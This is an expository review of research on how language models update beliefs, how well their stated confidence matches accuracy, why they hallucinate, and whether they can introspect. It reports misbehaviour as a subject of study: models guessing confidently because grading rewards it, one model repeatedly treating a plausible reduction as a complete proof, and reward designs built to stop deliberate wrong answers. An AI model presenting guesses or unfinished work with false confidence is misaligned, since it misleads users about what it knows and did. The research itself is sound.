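The same evidence may have less effect late in an interaction than at the start. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this with three open models in simple games with a choice of two moves, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player has a secret role. In the two-choice games, a model might face an opponent that plays A either 80% or 40% of the time. Each A should double the odds that the opponent is the 80% type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12.

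The researchers used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient but calculated the expected updates from models of the opponents' behavior, so their version tests whether updates are correct as well as consistent. They measured the language models' beliefs from their outputs and from probes on their activations. The probed beliefs were initially much closer to Bayesian than the stated ones, but the coefficient for the probed beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-move games and by turn 3 of the other two games. Llama 3.1 70B's updates in the two-move games were about the right size early on and too small later.

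Some of this decline could come from the probes. If a model is nearly certain of the opponent's type, doubling the odds only moves its credence from, say, 98% to 99%, which a probe could easily miss. But Llama 3.1 70B also made too little use of opponents' actions when it reported its beliefs in words. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs in poker with two ideal answers, one based only on the cards and one that also took the opponent's actions into account. The beliefs were slightly closer to the answer based only on the cards.

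A model may update too little because it fails to take in new evidence, or too much because it fails to hold on to what it has learned. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefTrack, a test that separates these failures. In one of its two tasks, a model has a list of possible rules for sets of three numbers, such as "ascending order" and "sum greater than 10". It sees examples labelled "yes" or "no" and reports every rule that still fits. If the set 3, 8, 1 is labelled "yes", the model should rule out ascending order and keep the rule about the sum. The other task is to find faults in an electrical circuit.

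The model fails to stay if it changes its list after receiving only redundant examples. It fails to update if it gets the list wrong after a correction. For example, if the label for 3, 8, 1 should have been "no", the model has to put ascending order back on its list and remove the rule about the sum. It fails to isolate if an irrelevant remark makes it answer incorrectly when it would otherwise have been right. Xu and colleagues tried three kinds of remark, and appeals to authority caused the most errors.

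On the task about rules, Qwen3.5-9B failed to stay in 47% of cases, to update in 60% and to isolate in 83.7%. These rates are high partly because a case counts as a failure if the model makes the error in any of several runs. With five runs, an error rate of 20% per run would produce a failure rate of 67%. Adding redundant examples made it harder for models to stay, and longer delays before a correction made it harder to update. BeliefTrack represents beliefs as lists of possibilities without probabilities, so it can't show whether a model changes its credences by the right amount.

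Agents that act in simulated households can fail to update their beliefs on what they observe. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which trained agents' reasoning had ignored a new observation. After acting, the agents typically held a strong but false belief about the result. The observation moved their beliefs slightly towards the truth, but not far enough to correct them. Because the researchers selected only cases of failure, the study describes the failure but doesn't measure how common it is.

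### What training has improved

Instructions alone did little to improve results on BeliefTrack. When Xu and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to keep track of valid evidence, ignore noise and reconsider rejected rules after corrections, its failures to update on the rule task rose from 60% to 69%. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, worked much better. The reward was the number of rules in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number in either. Training on the rule task reduced failures to stay to 6% and failures to update to 8%. On the circuit task, which the model had not trained on, failures to update fell from 62.7% to 21.4%.

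The trained model also ignored irrelevant remarks more often, although its training examples contained none. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter its context too strictly could stop responding to legitimate feedback. BeliefTrack defines in advance which statements count as evidence, but a real user's complaint may contain both pressure and a valid correction.

Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on those of its own posteriors that came closest to Bayes' rule. The total effect of adding the user's opinion fell from 1.161 to 0.776. The extra effect of the user's opinion over another person's fell further, from 1.163 to 0.120, but largely because the model had learned to treat other people's opinions more like the user's. The effect of another person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657. When the researchers asked for each probability five times, the total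 effect of the user's opinion rose from 0.505 to 0.774. A second method, which trained the model to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers, reduced the total effect under both ways of asking, to 0.696 and 0.344 respectively.

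## Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still be far too confident, because the rule only governs how its credences relate to each other. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. A calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it states 90% confidence. One wrong answer at 90% is therefore weak evidence about a model's calibration, since one in ten such answers should be wrong.

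### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence for ten of them and 60% for the other ten, and it gets six right in each group. Its confidence is 30 percentage points too high in the 90% group and exactly right in the 60% group. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

ECE = (10/20) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.15

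The model got 12 of the 20 right, so it could have had an ECE of zero by stating 60% every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that any model can do this by always stating its average success rate. Its confidence would then be calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. A study therefore also has to report the AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A constant confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The original 20 answers also have an AUROC of 0.5, because those at 90% were right no more often than those at 60%.

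Models state many confidences, so researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The choice of bins changes the result. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 80% confidence, all of them right, and ten at 90%, seven of them right. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 20 points, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. In one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the gaps cancel and the ECE is zero.

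Very narrow bins have the opposite problem, because they add chance variation to the measured error. If every bin held a single answer at 90% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 10 percentage points for each right answer and 90 for each wrong one. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have an expected ECE of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

### The Brier score in three parts

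The Brier score needs no bins, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. When all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is high when accuracy varies a lot from one confidence level to another. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy multiplied by the overall error rate. In each row of this table, the model gets 12 of 20 answers right, so the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

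| Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten, 60% for ten | 6 and 6 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.285 |
| 60% for all twenty | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% for ten, 30% for ten | 9 and 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

Because of the uncertainty term, a model can get a better Brier score just by facing easier questions. If it always stated its average success rate as its confidence, its score would equal the uncertainty term, which makes that score a useful baseline. If the model's actual score is lower than this baseline, its stated confidence adds information. The uncertainty term can't exceed 0.25, so a Brier score above 0.25 always indicates miscalibration.

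### The same answers under different protocols

Many studies have compared how well a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities predict its accuracy, with conflicting results. One reason is that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it, as Kim and Kang showed in an experiment. They compared the two measures on the same answers, using five models on each of four sets of questions.

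When Kim and Kang measured token probabilities after the bare question, the average AUROC was 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When they used the prompt that had originally asked for the answer and the confidence, the AUROC for token probabilities rose to 0.757. For the same answers, stated confidence therefore looks more informative than token probabilities with the bare question, but less informative with the longer prompt. The better measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear cases, and also in 8 when they compared ECE instead.

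The ECE results depended on how difficult the questions were. Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and always too high, on average, after the longer prompt. The higher numbers were usually closer to the model's accuracy in combinations where it got more than half the questions right, and never where it got fewer than half right. Better calibration in such a comparison may therefore only mean that the numbers happened to be about right for those questions.

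Kim and Kang (May 2026) found that most of the change came from the instruction rather than from where the answer began. Even asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, made a large difference. Changing the prompt moved the ECE gap between the two measures by an average of 0.287, while changing how ECE was estimated moved it by only 0.005 to 0.027. They found the same shift in models with up to 72 billion weights, and a weaker one in base models.

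### Many wordings of one answer

A model may be certain that John F. Kennedy was the US president in 1962 but divide its probability among several versions of his name. If it gives 0.5 to "Kennedy", 0.3 to "John F. Kennedy" and 0.2 to "JFK", no single version has a probability above 0.5. Adding these probabilities gives the model's full confidence in the answer, but someone has to decide which versions mean the same thing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe grouping sampled answers by meaning as a starting point, not an agreed standard.

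Another problem is that longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.59. Kim and Kang used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 here and doesn't fall just because an answer is longer. But this mean isn't the probability of producing the answer, and there is no particular reason why it should equal the chance that the answer is right.

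Asking a model "How likely is it that your answer is correct?" may not avoid these difficulties, even though the question is about what the answer means. When Kim and Kang supplied two accepted forms of the same correct answer, the models' stated confidence depended on which form they saw. It also hardly distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones that other models had given. For an essay or a summary, which may contain many claims, researchers haven't agreed on what should count as correct.

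### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Suppose a base model gives 80% to the option it favours on a set of two-option questions, but that option is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimizes the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text that follows. This average is 0.78 if the model gives its favoured option 80% and 0.67 if it gives 60%, so training pushes the probability down towards the true frequency. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. If rescaling a model's probabilities would improve their fit, training hasn't yet reached a minimum.

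Rewarding right answers favours always picking the most likely option. If option A is right 60% of the time and option B the other 40%, a model that picks A with a probability of 0.6 and B otherwise is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that always picks A is right 60% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 1, even if the model's evidence makes A only 60% likely.

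The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was noticeably worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of other benchmarks but none on calibration, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

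Developers of fully open models publish versions from each stage of post-training, so outside researchers can measure how confidence and accuracy change between stages. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared stages of four such models with 3 to 8 billion weights: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The gap between the average probability of the chosen option and the accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider after the stage that trains models on preferred responses than before it. The four models are related, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

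Some of the miscalibration in post-trained models is easy to correct. Moon cites a 2022 finding by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that a post-trained model's probabilities looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature setting. This adjustment makes all the probabilities less extreme without changing their order, so the model's probabilities still distinguished its better answers from its worse ones. The adjustment doesn't help a user who sees only the model's words.

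### Hard questions and easy questions

Developers' reports rarely cover calibration, so the evidence on recent models comes mostly from independent tests. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

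The average hides a difference between hard and easy questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all except Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% to 55% as questions get harder, but confidence falls only from 90% to 75%, the model is underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones.

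LifeEval is a test designed to control the difficulty of the questions. It gives a model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to predict their age at death and estimate the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Each estimate is scored against the actual chance, taken from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models estimated a 34.2% chance on average, but the actual chance was 9.6%.

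Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Some of the difference may come from size and age, because the chat models included Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3. But DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on the same base model, and the ECE was 0.124 for V3 and 0.031 for R1, so training to reason probably helped. However, LifeEval makes the difficulty unusually easy to see, since a one-year margin is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year one.

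ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models in July 2026 on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A fourth group was meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model that guessed at random among the four options and stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367.

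A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but their accuracy was quite different. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The confidence it actually stated improved on that score by 28%. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly, would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence, and improved on that by about half. By this measure, the volunteer was better at judging which of their answers were right, and Gemini made up for it by answering more questions correctly. One volunteer is too few to draw conclusions about people in general.

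More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the highest. On the unknowable questions, the best models were slightly underconfident. They tended to state 25% confidence but were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

### Forecasts and open conjectures

Scores on ordinary forecasting questions are harder to interpret. Without the frequencies of the events, the Brier scores from Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts don't show whether the models were miscalibrated or just uninformed. But in He and colleagues' 2025 study, some combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.25, which is worse than always answering 50%, so those forecasts were miscalibrated.

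*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, August 2026) tested a model's forecasts about its own work. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, gave a probability for each, and then tried to solve them all. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved, badly stated or unclear. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 (about 10%), with proofs checked by computer.

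| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The average stated probability was 61.7%, the success rate was 10.3%, and the expected calibration error was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50% or the score of about 0.09 from always stating 10.3%.

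The model solved nine open conjectures in a few weeks, which is impressive, but the way it chose them made overconfidence likely. Most open conjectures are very hard, so when a model picks the ones that look easiest, it will often pick problems whose difficulty it has underestimated. A calibrated forecaster would lower its probabilities to account for this. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a complete proof.

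The probabilities were still of some use for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, but only 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. They also weren't all independent, since one line of argument settled three linked problems and another settled two. The experiment didn't test how well the model ranks problems it thinks it is unlikely to solve, because the model left those off the list.

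### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two steps, starting with base models. If a person's birthday appears once or never in the training data, a model can't work it out from a pattern. But a base model imitates text in which people state birthdays, so it will state them too, often wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the error rate on facts like birthdays is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

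Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, and the second step explains why it often doesn't. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a credence of *p* in its best answer, its expected score is *p* for giving that answer and zero for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

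Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model with a credence of 0.8 expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, while one with a credence of 0.6 expects to lose 0.6 points and should abstain.

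*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected a method that made the models more reliable.

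The proof that guessing raises a model's expected score is simple and correct, but it has limits. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that it is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random guess is sometimes right. For an open question, such as the title of an obscure dissertation, a model with no relevant information gains almost nothing by guessing. The proof also covers only whether a model answers, not how confident it says it is. Under the usual grading, a model could guess every time, add "I'm only 10% sure", and lose no points. This grading gives a model no reason to be honest about its confidence, but it doesn't directly reward overstating it either.

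The remedy also works only if models respond to the threshold, and Moon found that small open models hardly do. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. One model responded to up to 40% of the questions in ways that no fixed set of credences could justify, such as abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one.

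Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Their failure to follow the rule therefore can't be entirely due to poor knowledge of their own accuracy. The four larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, as Moon reports, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would all have scored better by never answering. Stating the threshold in an evaluation can reveal this failure but doesn't correct it, though rewarding models for doing well on such evaluations might.

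Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, raises a commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, arguing that users would leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. Tangermann, in *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, reports Xing's conclusion that AI companies have little economic reason to fix the problem. If so, changing the benchmarks won't be enough, because the market also rewards guessing. But instead of saying "I don't know", a chatbot can give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right, provided that its confidence is calibrated.

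### Training with a Brier reward

Developers can use training to give models the missing incentive to admit uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives a model some reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

Another method, called RLCR, rewards accurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and its reward is

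reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the answer's Brier score, which is lowest on average when the model states its real chance of being right. With honest confidence, the expected reward is *p*², which rises with the chance *p* of being right. The model therefore can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating a confidence of zero.

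In practice, the reward has less effect than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that before this training, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% is rarely rewarded for it, even on hard questions where 30% would earn a higher reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't improve. The model had mostly shifted between a few high confidence levels until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

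Their solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence:

target = ½ × share of the 50 answers that are right + ½ × *z*

If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the target confidence is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the success rate. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model trains on low and medium confidence as well as high. It learns the targets for all the chosen answers but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

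The results for Qwen3-8B, published in September 2026, are averages over eight sets of mathematical questions and eight sets on other subjects. The training was on mathematics.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
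| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT improved both measures with all five kinds of confidence reward that Wang and colleagues tried, and accuracy didn't fall. It also lowered a small Gemma 4 model's average ECE on six sets of questions, from 0.234 with RLCR alone to 0.125.

### New subjects and African languages

The ECE fell at least as much on the other subjects as in mathematics, but it started higher, and the model's confidence remained much less useful on those subjects. After CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3-8B answered 45.7% of the questions on other subjects correctly and had a Brier score of 0.232. It would have scored 0.248 by stating 45.7% every time, so its confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant. With RLCR alone, it scored 0.311, worse than a constant would have. In mathematics, the model trained with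 both methods scored 0.128, compared with 0.220 for a constant. A developer who trains and tests calibration on the same subject will therefore overestimate how reliable the model's confidence is on others.

Confidence can also become less informative when the language changes. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (November 2026), Grimbly tested open models in English and 16 African languages, using professional translations of the same multiple-choice questions. The main comparison used token probabilities as the measure of confidence for seven models with 7 to 32 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B. The average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were also only about half as accurate.

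The models may be worse at judging their answers in African languages, or the questions may be harder for them in those languages. Grimbly removed the easiest English questions until accuracy in English was as low as in the African languages. The difference in AUROC nearly disappeared, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on hard English questions too. But when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the difference remained, depending on the method. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because even these questions were usually harder in an African language than in English.

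How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy affects how often people can rely on it. Suppose a clinic wants a model to make no more errors in an African language than in English, so it refers the least confident answers to a person. The model could then answer only 7.6% of the questions. If its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 50.8% without any change to the answers themselves.

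Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Grimbly used some of the questions to fit a curve that converts each model's confidence in each language into a more accurate probability. On the remaining questions, the ECE in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But the curve always rises, so it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and the share of questions the models could safely answer stayed at about 7.5%.

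In the African languages, confidence stated in words was less well calibrated than token probabilities on the same questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.561 compared with 0.429. In English, the two were about equally well calibrated. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 percentage points and the AUROC by 0.06 in the eight models smaller than 32 billion weights.

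## Whether models know what they themselves believe

A well-calibrated model may still have no knowledge of its own beliefs. It may report low confidence on questions about minor medieval battles only because it has learned that such questions are hard, which anyone could say without examining the model. To know its own beliefs, a model needs true second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs, such as the belief that its credence in "vitamin C doesn't prevent colds" is about 0.9.

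### True reports and their causes

A model can describe itself correctly without inspecting its own structure. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to. Besides accuracy, Lindsey therefore requires that the internal state being reported cause the report, so that a different state would have produced a different report.

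A model's report about its own state isn't necessarily introspective even if the state caused it, because the state may affect the report only through text that everyone can read. A model that keeps mentioning the sea may read its own sentences and conclude that it is preoccupied with the sea. Its preoccupation caused the report, but any reader could have reached the same conclusion. Researchers who look for introspection want a report that depends on the state through an internal route that isn't available to someone reading the text.

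On one philosophical account, people answer "Do I believe this?" just by considering whether it is true. A model that did so would report its view of vitamin C correctly, and the view would cause the report, but the model wouldn't need to represent the view as its own. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this counts as self-knowledge on some theories, but they count it as introspection only if the model represents its own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations passed a certain size would be reliable, but it would not meet this standard.

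### Predicting one's own knowledge

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. They also had models judge the probability that a proposed answer was true. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to test whether such predictions draw on self-knowledge. The predictions should remain calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question, where a learned rule, such as that questions about battles are hard, is unlikely to help. A model should also predict its own successes better than another model trained on the same record of them. Several studies, including Kadavath's, found some transfer to new questions. Kadavath and colleagues also ran the comparison between models, with mixed but generally positive results on models of about GPT-3's ability.

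Later work found that information about how likely a model is to answer correctly is present before it writes its answer. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question 50 times. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt gave scores that correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers. The prompt didn't mention confidence. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when asked how sure it is.

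### The privileged-access test

Binder and colleagues extended the comparison between models from knowledge to behaviour in general. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outsider who has seen the same record of its behaviour lacks. To test for this, they trained one model on facts about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts, and had both predict what the first would do on new tasks.

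The questions were about a property of the model's own response, so that the model couldn't pass just by responding as usual. For example, if a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer to a question about the second character is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, greater ability can't explain the advantage. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

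Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

They suggest that the model simulates its own response and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or the sentiment of a film review, since a long response is hard to simulate in one step. Simulation gives a model privileged access without requiring it to have any beliefs about itself. The advantage also didn't extend to predicting whether Llama's answers would change in response to hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", a kind of self-knowledge that matters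 more for belief. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Similar models and later replications

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two models differ. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for training. It compared the probabilities a model gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence with the model's answer when asked which was better. If the model consulted its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them more closely than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model.

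Song and colleagues found that models didn't use privileged access to their own probabilities when answering questions about grammar. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and similarity between models accounted for any apparent advantage a model had in matching its own probabilities. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same result. But a model can answer a grammar question well from its knowledge of English, without consulting its own probabilities, so the result doesn't show that the models lacked privileged access. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models to predict themselves, and Binder's models needed that training.

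*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a more direct test of what a model knows about itself. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its sampling temperature had been high or low, and other models judged the same sentence. The model that wrote the sentence could have an advantage if it compared the words with the probabilities it had given them. But models judged their own temperature no better than they judged others', according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

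Later results also conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations explained them better than other models did, including more capable ones. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models did, but the other models came from different families, so similarity could account for some of the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would change an answer, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

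The evidence for this advantage is strongest for simple properties that a model can compute in one step. Comparing each model with a nearly identical one, as Song and colleagues did, would show how much of the advantage remains in the studies that found one.

### Inserted concepts

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing a model's internal state themselves. In experiments that Anthropic first released in 2025, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that represented bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey added these numbers to Claude's activations, told it that a researcher might insert a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

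A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported a thought, and named it correctly before mentioning the concept in any other way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When nothing was inserted, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials. The insertions didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain its success.

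In one strange failure, the inserted concept affected the model's reply, but the model did not report detecting it. After "ocean" was inserted, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another experiment tested whether a model could recognize its own intentions. Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's previous reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before that reply, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

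### Detecting something without knowing what

Follow-up studies in 2026 found that noticing an insertion and naming it are largely separate. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Qwen noticed an insertion in 53.9% of its usable responses at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had been detecting the inserted concept imperfectly, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

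Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, but other controls were less reassuring. At one setting, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. At many layers, it reported an insertion in another model as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore relied on the layers where it reported insertions in itself clearly more often.

The separation may not hold for every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B both noticed and named inserted concepts in 34.7% of cases when asked about thoughts, but named them in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the insertion had just made the model say the word, it should have done so under either prompt. Of the models that could follow the second prompt, only Gemma 3 27B showed this difference.

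*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an inserted thought. Certain internal features make the model answer "no" by default. An inserted thought activates features in earlier layers that suppress them. The base model lacks this mechanism, and it reported a thought about 40% of the time whether or not one had been inserted. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability to tell whether a thought had been inserted first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

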